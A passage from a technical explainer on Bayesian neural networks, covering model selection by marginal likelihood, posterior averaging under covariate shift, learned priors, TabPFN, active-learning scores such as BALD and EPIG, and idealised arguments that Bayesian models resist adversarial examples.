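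$$\underbrace{\frac{v\,(y_1 + \dots + y_n)^2}{2(1 + nv)}}_{\text{fit}} \; - \; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + nv)}_{\text{complexity penalty}}$$

Suppose there are two measurements, 1 and 2.

| Prior variance | Posterior mean | Fit | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.49 | 2.24 | 2.65 | −0.41 |

The narrow prior fits badly, and the wide one fits well but gets a large penalty, so the middle one has the highest total. A developer who chooses this way needn't set aside labelled examples to compare models, which helps when there are few. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes picking the model with the highest marginal likelihood as common practice, and notes that ensembles do not yet offer a way to do Bayesian model selection.

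The marginal likelihood, however, is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each example in turn, after learning from the earlier ones, so it does not measure how well the trained model will predict. In the table's example, the prior with variance 100 gives the first measurement a density of 0.04, compared with 0.22 for the prior with variance 1. For the second measurement, the wide prior gives the higher density, 0.22 against 0.15. Its marginal likelihood is lower only because it predicted poorly before it had any data, which matters little to someone who will use the model after training.

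*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, 2022) shows that the marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with performance on new data, and that using it to choose a model can lead to underfitting or overfitting. The conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the predictions for an initial portion of the data, is a partial remedy. The penalty in the marginal likelihood affects only the choice between models. Once the developer has fixed the architecture and the prior, the marginal likelihood is the same constant for every parameter setting and does not affect the predictions.

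### What averaging adds in a nonlinear network

In a nonlinear network, the average of the predictions can differ from the prediction made with the average weights. For example, suppose a network computes $a \tanh(bx)$, where tanh is an S-shaped curve through zero. The settings $a = b = 1$ and $a = b = -1$ give the same prediction for every input, such as 0.76 at $x = 1$, but the setting halfway between them, $a = b = 0$, always predicts 0. The posterior mean can therefore be a useless network even when every sampled network is good, and averaging the predictions is no longer equivalent to using one well-chosen setting.

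Averaging improves accuracy when the sampled networks make different mistakes. If three classifiers are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% when they all make the same mistakes. Averaging also reduces the loss from confident errors. The earlier pair of networks gave the correct class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Picking one of them at random gives an average loss of 3.3 bits, while averaging their predictions gives a loss of 1 bit.

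These benefits depend on the sampled networks being reasonably good, and with few examples they may not be. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, a follow-up to the large HMC study, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on subsets of MNIST's handwritten digits. They compared the average over HMC samples with a single network trained in the ordinary way with weight decay.

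| Training digits | Single network (%) | HMC average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4 | 53.4 |
| 100 | 74.3 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 90.2 | 90.3 |

Contrary to the claim that averaging helps with small datasets, the Bayesian average was 13 points worse with 50 digits and matched the other method only at 1,000. The experiment was small, with one architecture and one dataset, but it isolates the effect of averaging better than most because HMC is the closest available approximation to the posterior and both methods used an uninformative prior centred on zero.

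### When the training data leave weights undetermined

The pixels at the edge of an MNIST picture are black, with a value of 0, in every training example. The network multiplies the weights attached to these pixels by 0, so the weights have no effect on the likelihood, and their posterior is identical to their prior. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks these weights to 0. HMC draws them at random from the prior, which harms predictions only when a new picture has edge pixels that aren't black.

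Suppose noise raises 100 of these pixels from 0 to 1, and the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the MNIST experiments. In each sampled network, the total input to a first-layer unit shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$. Averaging the predictions would cancel these shifts in a linear model, but not in a network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If a unit's input was 0, shifts of +1 and −1 produce outputs of 1 and 0, which average to 0.5 instead of 0. Later layers receive these distorted values, and averaging the final predictions cannot undo the distortion.

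Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with any weighted sum of pixels that stays constant across the training set. They tested this by adding noise to MNIST pictures along the 50 directions in which the training pictures varied least. This noise reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average but not that of the single network. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. The result also suggests why HMC did badly with so few digits. Fifty pictures can vary in at most 49 independent directions, while an MNIST picture has 784 pixels. The data therefore leave most combinations of first-layer weights undetermined, even though new digits vary in some of the corresponding directions.

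The problem persists with large datasets if the inputs change after training, which researchers call covariate shift when the correct label for a given input stays the same. The HMC average for ResNet-20 beat a single network on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, but on heavily pixelated ones its accuracy fell to 44%, while the single network's fell to 69%. When convolutional networks trained on MNIST were tested on photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian averages were nearly 20 points less accurate than both a single network and a deep ensemble. Cooling the posterior helped with some kinds of noise but made little difference overall.

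Deep ensembles avoid most of the damage because each member is trained in the ordinary way, which shrinks the undetermined weights. Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG also stay close to ordinary solutions. These methods' good record on corrupted images therefore comes partly from their distance from the posterior. *Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) supports this reading. HMC was again generally the least accurate method on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and a new sampler, whose predictions resembled HMC's, got sharply worse as the corruption increased. A deep ensemble was more accurate than the new sampler at every corruption level.

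### Repairs to the prior and the likelihood

These failures could mean that Bayesian averaging is unsuitable or only that the usual prior is wrong. Izmailov and colleagues favour blaming the prior, and designed one called EmpCov to fix it. For the first layer's weights $w^1$ it is

$$p(w^1) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The prior is wide in directions where the training pictures vary and almost zero elsewhere, so the random weights that caused the trouble become very small. EmpCov made the Bayesian average much more accurate on noisy pictures and broadly competitive with deep ensembles. It did not help when the researchers planted misleading pixels that matched the label in training but not in testing. Those pixels vary a lot across the training set,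 so EmpCov gives them large weights.

Wang and Aitchison (2022), in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, corrected the test data instead of changing the prior. Their method, ShiftMatch, takes a batch of corrupted images and rescales the signals at each layer so that their means and spatial correlations match those from training. It needs no retraining, so they applied it to the HMC samples that the earlier study had published. At the strongest level of corruption, it raised the accuracy of the HMC average by 24.6 points, which made it better than a plain deep ensemble. That comparison favours HMC, because the plain ensemble had no access to the corrupted batch. The same correction raised the ensemble's accuracy by 12.4 points.

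*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a prior that depends on the test input as well as the training inputs, so the posterior can widen when a new input comes from a different distribution. Like the other repairs, this one improves averaging only by adding information about the inputs that the standard bell-curve prior leaves out.

### Priors learned from other data

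A much richer source of knowledge is a network that has already learned from another dataset. Most developers use one through transfer learning: they start from the pretrained parameters and continue training on the new task. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, turned the pretrained network into a prior instead, in three steps:

1. Run SWAG on a network pretrained on ImageNet to obtain a bell curve over the parameters with a mean and a covariance.
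2. Widen the bell curve by a factor $\lambda$, because parameters that suit one task may not suit the next. Choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on held-out examples.
3. Use the widened curve as the prior for the new task, then either train a single network with it or sample ten networks from the posterior and average them.

For each weight, the prior's centre moves from 0 to a value that worked on similar data. The prior's width also differs by direction in weight space. The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10 with as few as 10 labelled pictures, using ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet photographs without their labels.

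With 1,000 labelled pictures, standard transfer learning reached 63.2% accuracy. Adding the learned prior raised a single network to 73.2%, and averaging ten sampled networks brought accuracy to 78.4%. About two thirds of the gain came from the prior and one third from averaging. An ensemble of ten networks with standard transfer learning reached only 67.7%, because its members all started from the same pretrained parameters, stayed close to one another and made similar mistakes. A BNN with a prior centred on zero, which used no information from the photographs, reached 55.1%.

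Averaging helped less on some other tasks. With 1,000 labelled pictures of flowers in 102 species, it raised accuracy from 91.8% to 92.2%. Averaging took about five times as much computation in training and ten times as much in prediction. The researchers chose the sampler's temperature from values between 1 and $10^{-8}$, so they may have averaged over a very cold posterior.

The size of these gains depends on how good the baseline is. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, repeated the single-network comparison with the same architecture and pretrained parameters. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method at each dataset size and corrected two errors in how the original code applied the prior. The accuracies below are percentages on CIFAR-10.

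| Study and method | 10 examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shwartz-Ziv: standard transfer | 16.4 | 39.0 | 63.2 | 89.1 | 95.6 |
| Shwartz-Ziv: ensemble of ten | 18.7 | 43.0 | 67.7 | 90.6 | 95.4 |
| Shwartz-Ziv: learned prior, one network | 24.1 | 50.7 | 73.2 | 91.1 | 95.8 |
| Shwartz-Ziv: learned prior, averaged | 26.2 | 56.9 | 78.4 | 92.2 | 96.0 |
| Harvey: standard transfer | 22.0 | 56.2 | 80.9 | 93.4 | 96.8 |
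| Harvey: learned prior, one network | 15.7 | 58.7 | 83.5 | 93.8 | 96.9 |

With 1,000 examples, Harvey and colleagues' standard transfer learning was nearly 18 points better than the figure in the original paper. It was also 2.5 points better than the original Bayesian average and used a tenth of the computation at prediction time. The learned prior still helped, but by 2.6 points instead of 10. With one example per class, the learned prior made results worse, as an overconfident prior would in the one-weight model.

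The benefit varied across the five datasets. With 5 to 300 training examples per class, the learned prior made little or no difference on flowers and skin lesions. It raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and on breeds of cats and dogs. For identifying aircraft models, it raised accuracy from 40.6% to 50.9% with 1,000 pictures. A simpler prior, which took only its centre from the pretrained network and had the same width in every direction, reached 51.3% there, so the largest gain did not depend on the elaborate covariance.

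Harvey and colleagues did not test averaging, so it may still help a well-tuned network. They expected a deep ensemble to improve on their results and left the comparison between tuned ensembles and full Bayesian averaging to later work. But their study removes the main evidence that the Bayesian pipeline as a whole beats ordinary transfer learning on CIFAR-10. The remaining evidence from Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues is their comparison of single and averaged networks with the same prior. Averaging helped at every training set size from 10 to 50,000 examples, though by only 0.2 points at 50,000.

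### Networks fitted to a prior

Prior-fitted networks get the benefit of a Bayesian average without sampling any parameters. The best known is TabPFN, a Prior Labs model that makes predictions from tables, such as a patient's risk of disease from a row of test results. Its developers pretrain it on synthetic datasets. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains that these datasets come from randomly constructed structural causal models, which are systems of equations that describe how some columns of a table influence others. The prior is therefore a computer program that generates plausible tables. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the first version's program also generated data from random BNNs.

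In each training step, the program generates a table and hides the labels of some rows. The network receives the complete rows as $D$ and the features of an incomplete row as $x$, and learns to predict the hidden label $y$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{D,\,x,\,y}\left[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\right]$$

where $q$ is the network's predicted probability. This loss is lowest when $q$ equals the posterior predictive under the program's prior, because no other prediction does better on average over the tables that the program generates. If the program produced only one-weight datasets with prior and noise variances of 1, the network would learn to centre its predictions on the sum of the measurements divided by $n + 1$, although nobody had given it the formula. To use a trained TabPFN, someone supplies a real table together with the new rows, and the network returns predictions with no change to its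 parameters.

The first TabPFN handled 1,000 rows and 100 features. The September 2026 version handles up to a million rows and 6,000 features, according to Prior Labs' report on it, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). The main rivals are gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and were the usual choice for tables for decades. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on the preceding version, the first win over carefully tuned trees on standard benchmarks came with the second TabPFN, which handled up to 10,000 rows. Prior Labs report that the best variant of TabPFN-3.5 ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, and won 96% of the comparisons with the strongest competitor that had no such pretraining. According to *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a rival model, 29 of TabArena's datasets have fewer than 10,000 rows.

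The advantage is greatest where data are scarce, as expected if it comes from the prior. *Beyond IID* (2026), whose contributors include researchers at Prior Labs, compared 11 methods on 142 datasets with at least 100 training rows. Such pretrained networks, including TabPFN-2.6, led on datasets with up to 10,000 rows and on those where the test rows resembled the training rows. Trees and conventional neural networks did better on very large datasets and on "grouped" ones, where the test rows come from a source missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed these gaps, but Prior Labs reports that tuned ensembles of conventional networks still lead on large datasets, grouped datasets, and those where the test rows come from a later period.

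Researchers outside the company found more mixed results. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on four of eight medical datasets. It led 0.842 to 0.828 on diabetes and 0.901 to 0.885 on heart disease, but both leads were smaller than the reported margins of error. It trailed 0.792 to 0.819 and 0.759 to 0.792 on two collections of intensive-care records, where the margins of error were much smaller than the gaps.

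TabPFN is the strongest evidence that Bayesian prediction can work well with little data, but it provides little evidence about whether averaging over a network's parameters helps, because it uses only one setting of its own parameters. It approximates an average over the processes that might have generated a table, and its competitors have no comparable prior. None of these benchmarks separates the effect of that average from the effect of pretraining on a vast number of synthetic tables.

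### Ensembles against larger networks

A fair test of averaging should let a single network use as much computation as the whole ensemble. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did not set out to test this, but their results allow a rough comparison because they also ran standard transfer learning with ResNet-101, which needs about twice as much computation as ResNet-50. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 examples and pretraining on labelled photographs, one ResNet-101 reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for ten ResNet-50s. The larger network was also at least as accurate as the ensemble at the four other dataset sizes. Results on the other three tasks were mixed, and ResNet-101 had a better pretrained starting point. Still, a small ensemble was not clearly the best use of the computation, probably because its members were too similar.

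Separately pretrained networks differ more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studied language models with a fixed supply of text and no limit on computation. The researchers first improved the training of a single model with stronger regularisation, which discourages it from memorising the text. Its loss then fell steadily as they added parameters, and they extrapolated this curve to estimate the limiting loss of an infinitely large model. Ensembles of independently trained models had a significantly lower limiting loss. At 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), a recipe combining repeated passes through the text, regularisation, larger models and ensembling needed 5.17 times less data than the baseline to reach the same loss.

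That saving comes from the whole recipe, and the comparison between ensembles and single models uses extrapolated limits, so it doesn't establish which is better for a given amount of computation. It does show that when text is scarce and computation is plentiful, adding parameters to one model eventually can't replace averaging several. The researchers then trained a single model, eight times smaller than the ensemble, to imitate the ensemble's predictions. It kept 83% of the improvement from ensembling, so one parameter setting could retain most of the benefit, although training it this way still required an ensemble to imitate.

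## Can a network's uncertainty choose which examples to label?

The comparisons so far gave every method the same labelled examples. A developer with many unlabelled examples and a small budget can instead use active learning to choose which ones to label. It works as a loop:

1. Train a network on a small labelled set.
2. Score the examples in the unlabelled pool with an acquisition function, a formula that estimates how useful each label would be.
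3. Pay an expert to label the examples with the highest scores.
4. Add them to the training set, retrain, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The baseline is to pick examples at random from the same pool. Active learning saves labels only if it reaches a given accuracy with fewer labels than random selection does.

### The BALD score

For a Bayesian, a label is useful if it narrows the posterior. Its value is then the expected drop in the posterior's entropy, averaged over the labels that the model considers possible:

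$$H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid y, x, D]\big]$$

Computing this directly is impractical because it requires a new posterior for each possible label of each candidate, or 500,000 posteriors for a pool of 50,000 digits in ten classes. The entropy of a distribution over millions of parameters is also very hard to estimate.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoided both problems. The expression is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, and mutual information is symmetric, so they could swap the two:

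$$\text{BALD}(x) = H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big]$$

Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) scores each unlabelled example by the epistemic part of the uncertainty about its label, which is the total uncertainty minus the aleatoric part. Computing the score requires only the current posterior and entropies over a few classes.

The two expressions agree for the earlier pair of networks, one of which gave a class a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. Before the label is known, the posterior is split evenly between the networks and has an entropy of 1 bit. Either label would shift the odds to 99 to 1 in favor of one network, leaving an entropy of 0.08 bits. The drop of 0.92 bits equals the epistemic uncertainty calculated from the predictions.

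BALD and total entropy can rank examples very differently. Suppose four sampled networks each give a probability that a digit is a 7 rather than a 1.

| Digit | The four networks | Total entropy (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Untidy | 0.80, 0.80, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Seven with a crossbar | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.74 |

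The order is reversed. Labelling the smudged digit would not favour any network over another, while labelling the crossed seven would nearly rule out either the fourth network or the other three. Houlsby and colleagues warned that choosing by total entropy can lead to repeatedly requesting labels in regions where the labels are noisy.

BALD accounts only for the next label. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that it is optimal for a single label in a single round but not, in general, over several rounds.

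### Label savings on digits and skin lesions

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) applied BALD to deep networks, using Monte Carlo dropout to sample them. They started with 20 labelled MNIST digits, labelled ten more in each round, and retrained from scratch every time.

| Rule | Labels for 90% accuracy | Labels for 95% accuracy | Accuracy with 1,000 labels (%) |
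|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 255 | 835 | 95.3 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 | 98.2 |
| Total entropy | 165 | 355 | 98.3 |
| Variation ratio | 120 | 295 | 98.4 |

BALD reached 95% accuracy with 60% fewer labels than random choice, but total entropy did nearly as well, and the variation ratio, which is one minus the highest averaged probability, did better. The experiment supports choosing examples by uncertainty but gives little reason to separate the epistemic part, perhaps because few MNIST digits are ambiguous. The same rules gave lower accuracy when the researchers scored digits with a single network instead of averaging over dropout samples. The label counts are averages of three runs and exclude 100 labelled digits used for tuning.

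They also tested BALD on 900 photographs of skin lesions, of which 173 were malignant. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, starting with 100 labelled photographs and adding 100 per round. The network learned to rank malignant lesions above benign ones faster with BALD than with random choice, and BALD chose more malignant lesions to label. After four rounds, the network was better than one trained on the whole pool, possibly because BALD had avoided photographs with unreliable labels. However, the test sets held only 200 photographs, and results differed greatly between the two random splits.

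### Why the top scorers are near-duplicates

Retraining a deep network after every label takes too long, so developers usually collect labels in batches. If they simply choose the examples with the highest BALD scores, the batch can fill up with near-duplicates. When one crossed seven scores highly, for example, so does every similar crossed seven in the pool.

Adding up the scores wrongly assumes that each label provides new information. Two copies of the crossed seven have a combined score of 1.48 bits, but their labels can only distinguish the fourth network from the other three, which provides at most 0.81 bits.

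Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, scored the whole batch jointly:

$$\text{BatchBALD}(x_1, \dots, x_b) = H[y_1, \dots, y_b \mid D] - \sum_{i=1}^{b} \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y_i \mid x_i, \theta]\big]$$

The first term is now the joint entropy of all the labels, which is smaller when some of them can be predicted from others. The two crossed sevens together score 0.79 bits, so the second copy adds only 0.06. One crossed seven and the untidy digit together score 0.83 bits. BatchBALD therefore ranks the mixed pair higher, whereas adding the individual BALD scores ranks the two copies higher, with 1.48 bits against 0.86.

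Finding the best batch would require checking every possible subset of the pool. Kirsch and colleagues build the batch greedily, each time adding the example that raises the joint score most, and prove that its score is at least 63% of the best possible. Computing the joint entropy still takes a lot of work, because ten digits that can each belong to ten classes have ten billion possible combinations of labels. After roughly the first four examples in a batch, they estimate the entropy from 10,000 sampled combinations.

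With batches of ten on MNIST, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels for 95% accuracy, and BALD needed 250. The original BALD experiment had needed 335, so changes to the network and its training saved more labels than the new score did. On other datasets the choice of score mattered more:

- When the pool contained three slightly noisy copies of every MNIST digit, BALD did worse than random choice, while BatchBALD did as well as before.
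- On EMNIST, which has letters as well as digits in 47 classes, BALD could not beat random choice even with batches of five. BatchBALD beat both.
- On CINIC-10, a set of small photographs, a pretrained network reached 59% accuracy with 1,170 labels under BatchBALD and 1,330 under BALD.

Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*, developed an approximation that makes larger batches practical. *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (2026) describes a simpler method, PowerBALD, which draws the batch at random but gives examples with higher BALD scores a better chance of being chosen. This makes near-duplicates less likely to fill the batch.

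### Information about predictions

Even labeling a varied batch may not improve the predictions that matter, because some information about the parameters has no effect on them. For example, MNIST's edge pixels are always black, so a label for an image with bright edges would narrow the posterior over the weights attached to those pixels but would not help with ordinary digits.

In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) constructed an extreme case in which a model learns a smooth curve. The user wants predictions for inputs between 0 and 1 but takes measurements ever further away and further apart. The information these measurements give about the curve grows without limit, while the information they give about the wanted predictions shrinks to zero.

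Their alternative, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), measures how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the label $y_*$ of a random target input $x_*$, drawn from the inputs that the model will have to classify:

$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\Big[H[y_* \mid x_*, D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[y_* \mid x_*, x, y, D]\big]\Big]$$

Computing EPIG requires no retraining. The sampled networks' predictions already show whether the two labels are linked, so that networks that favour a 7 for the candidate also tend to favour a particular label for the target. If the four networks in the table gave identical predictions for every target digit, the crossed seven's EPIG would be zero, but its BALD score would still be 0.74. For classification, EPIG takes more computation than BALD because it compares every candidate with many targets.

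The idea goes back to David MacKay's 1992 work, as *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) acknowledges. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) derives BALD and EPIG from one general formula, in which the user specifies what to learn about and how to measure the remaining uncertainty.

Bickford Smith and colleagues compared the scores on MNIST over 20 runs with up to 300 labels. EPIG beat both BALD and random choice. Its lead over BALD was largest when the task was to tell ones from sevens but the pool contained all ten digits, so most of the pool was irrelevant. In an artificial task with two-dimensional inputs and a pool of 100,000, BALD did far worse than random choice because it kept selecting extreme points. BALD got worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more extreme points.

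*Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) also found BALD wasteful when the pool contained irrelevant pictures. With a pool of half MNIST digits and half photographs of clothing, BALD needed 307 labels to reach 96% accuracy on digits, and a rival score called DIAL needed 240. With digits alone, BALD needed 209 labels to reach 95%, and DIAL needed 169.

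### Stronger baselines

Most of these savings are relative to a small network that learns only from its labelled examples. In *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020) found that the advantage over random choice appeared only under particular experimental conditions. When they tuned the network properly and used modern regularisation, every method, including random choice, improved, and the differences between them became negligible.

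A network can also learn from the unlabelled examples in the pool. *Deep Bayesian Active Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) trained a network on both labelled and unlabelled MNIST digits. Without active selection, it reached 96.1% accuracy with 100 labels and 97.1% with 300, whereas Gal and colleagues had needed 335 labels chosen by BALD to reach 95%. Learning from unlabelled digits therefore saved more labels than active selection did, but adding active selection still raised the accuracy with 300 labels to 97.9%.

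Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, compared active learning with data augmentation and pretraining on larger colour images. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and photographs of six types of scene. They added 500 labels per round, up to totals of 10,000, 30,000 and 20,000 respectively, and ran every experiment 20 times. Active learning alone raised average accuracy over the rounds by 1–4% relative to choosing examples at random. Data augmentation and pretraining, with examples chosen at random, raised it by up to 60%.

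When Werner and colleagues combined active learning with the best augmentation and pretraining for each dataset, some selection rules still did significantly better than random choice in statistical tests. Margin sampling, which picks the images where the network's top two classes are closest in probability, did as well as much more complex rules and needs only one network. The study did not test BALD, so it does not rule out a benefit from using a posterior, but a Bayesian method would have to improve on margin sampling, which already gives a small gain over random choice.

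Such small gains are hard to distinguish from noise. According to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, the reported accuracy of random selection differs by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. A study that runs this baseline only once can therefore find an advantage that doesn't exist. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023) identified five common flaws in how researchers test active learning, and found no earlier study that avoided all of them. *nnActive* (2025) found four flaws in research on three-dimensional medical scans, including testing in too few settings.

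### Pretrained networks and messy pools

The benchmarks may also understate the benefit of active learning. Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024), in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, point out that researchers usually draw from curated pools, where almost any image is worth labelling and random selection does well. Selection matters more when the pool contains many irrelevant examples. But BALD tends to pick those examples, so such a pool needs a more suitable score.

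Their own method starts with a network pretrained on unlabelled data, keeps its parameters fixed, and places a small Bayesian classifier on top. Only the classifier needs updating when new labels arrive, so the update can follow Bayes' rule much more closely. This method predicted far better than the usual approach, which trains a whole BNN on the labelled examples. In this setting, EPIG reliably improved on choosing examples at random, while BALD sometimes did worse.

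Some of BALD's problems may come from poor uncertainty estimates. Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth trained networks on 10 MNIST images and then on 10,000. With deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference, much of the uncertainty that the entropy split had classed as aleatoric with 10 images disappeared with 10,000. Because more labels removed this uncertainty, it must have been epistemic, and BALD had been wrong to subtract it.

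Prior-fitted networks such as TabPFN offer another way to update predictions with little computation. *When, Where, How* (2026) computes EPIG with a frozen network of this kind. It adds a candidate row to the table with each possible label in turn, and measures how much the predictions for the target rows change. This requires no posterior over the network's parameters. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) applies BALD to much larger models that handle both text and images, with a posterior over a small set of added parameters. Scoring the pool was the main bottleneck, so each round scores only 1,000 randomly chosen candidates and requests labels for ten.

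Whether active learning beats random selection can depend on how accuracy is measured. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) tested it on the design of the rubber channels that guide car windows. With about 76,000 labels, active learning explained 98.4% of the variance in the test data, compared with 97.4% for the best random selection, which used 60,000. But active learning reduced the largest errors while making typical ones worse, so its average absolute error was 0.063, compared with 0.050 for random selection.

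The ranking of rules for choosing examples can also change when they are judged by resistance to attack. *Robust Active Learning* (2021) combined active learning with adversarial training and compared 11 rules, including random choice. BALD was one of the few that beat random choice on ordinary test images, but under attack, random choice was significantly better than all the others.

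## Why might an ideal Bayesian network resist adversarial inputs?

Much of the belief that Bayesian networks resist attack comes from theorems about idealised versions of them. Gal and Smith (*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, 2018) argued that an attacker cannot produce a confident mistake if the model's uncertainty rises fast enough as inputs become less familiar. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, 2020) argued that averaging over the posterior removes the gradient an attacker would follow. Bortolussi and colleagues later proved a version of this for infinitely wide networks. The practical value of these results depends mostly on whether real networks and data meet their assumptions.

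### An argument from uncertainty

Gal and Smith call an input adversarial if it lies far from the training data but the model still classifies it confidently, as happens with some meaningless "garbage" images. They also call an input adversarial if it is a slightly altered version of another input and the model confidently puts the two in different classes. This definition sets no fixed limit on the size of the alteration, and it is more lenient than robust accuracy. If a model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.6, robust accuracy counts that as a failure, but the input isn't adversarial under Gal and Smith's definition because the model isn't confident.

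The proof concerns a model with two classes whose output $p$, the averaged probability of class 1, changes continuously with the input. The model counts as confident if $p$ is above $1-\tau$ or below $\tau$, for a small threshold such as $\tau = 0.1$. There are four premises:

1. No training input appears with both labels.
2. The model has every invariance of the data. An invariance is a change that never affects the correct label, such as moving a digit slightly to the left. Because the model ignores such changes, one training picture does the work of all its shifted copies.
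3. Every network in the average gives a probability of 1 to the correct label of each training picture and each copy.
4. Outside a small ball around each of these pictures, the epistemic uncertainty is greater than $H(\tau)$, the entropy of a prediction that gives one class a probability of $\tau$.

Because $p$ is continuous and is exactly 0 or 1 at the centre of each ball, the model predicts the same class with confidence for some distance around the centre. That distance gives the ball its radius. An altered picture inside the ball therefore gets the same label as the picture at the centre.

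If the altered picture is outside all the balls, the fourth premise applies, so epistemic uncertainty exceeds $H(\tau)$. Total uncertainty includes epistemic uncertainty, so it exceeds $H(\tau)$ too, which is possible only if $p$ lies between $\tau$ and $1-\tau$. For $\tau = 0.1$, $H(\tau)$ is about 0.47 bits. If nine of ten sampled networks were certain of one class and the tenth of the other, the epistemic uncertainty would be exactly $H(\tau)$ and the averaged prediction would be 0.9. More disagreement than that makes the model unconfident, so the picture isn't adversarial.

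The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, and Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved that any model satisfies it. No continuous model can satisfy the premise as literally stated. At the edge of the balls, the averaged prediction is still at least $1-\tau$ or at most $\tau$, so its total uncertainty is at most $H(\tau)$, yet the premise requires the epistemic part alone to be larger. A real model needs a transition zone where uncertainty rises, and the theorem does not cover inputs in that zone. The proof also assumes that every input inside a ball should have the label of the ball's centre. That is reasonable for a tiny ball, but the size of the balls depends on the model, not on what the pictures show.

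### Two spheres

The premise about invariances rules out a model that is unsure about everything except exact copies of its training pictures. Such a model trivially has no adversarial inputs, but it is useless because it also rejects ordinary new pictures.

Gal and Smith illustrate this with a dataset from Gilmer and colleagues. The inputs are points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point lies on. Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary network on 50 million points, and an attack that moved points along the spheres still found points that it misclassified.

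If a model ignores rotations, its prediction depends only on a point's distance from the centre. It therefore treats all points on one sphere as the same input, so two training examples, one from each sphere, are enough to classify both spheres perfectly. At other distances, such as 1.15 or 5, the examples don't determine the answer. Networks sampled from an ideal BNN give different predictions there, while a single network may make a confident prediction that the data don't support.

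| Idealised model | Confident errors on the spheres | Confident errors elsewhere | Recognises new points on the spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Possible | Possible | Yes |
| Single network that ignores rotations | None | Possible | Yes |
| BNN | None | None | Few |
| BNN that ignores rotations | None | None | Yes |

Bekasov and Murray tried this with actual posterior samples in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018). They used 1,000 training points in 500 dimensions. Their model was logistic regression on the squared coordinates, which is much simpler than a neural network. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, so it can represent the correct answer, a sphere. They searched the spheres for the point where the model gave the wrong class the highest probability.

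| Method | Average probability of the correct class on ordinary points | Highest probability of the wrong class found |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 |
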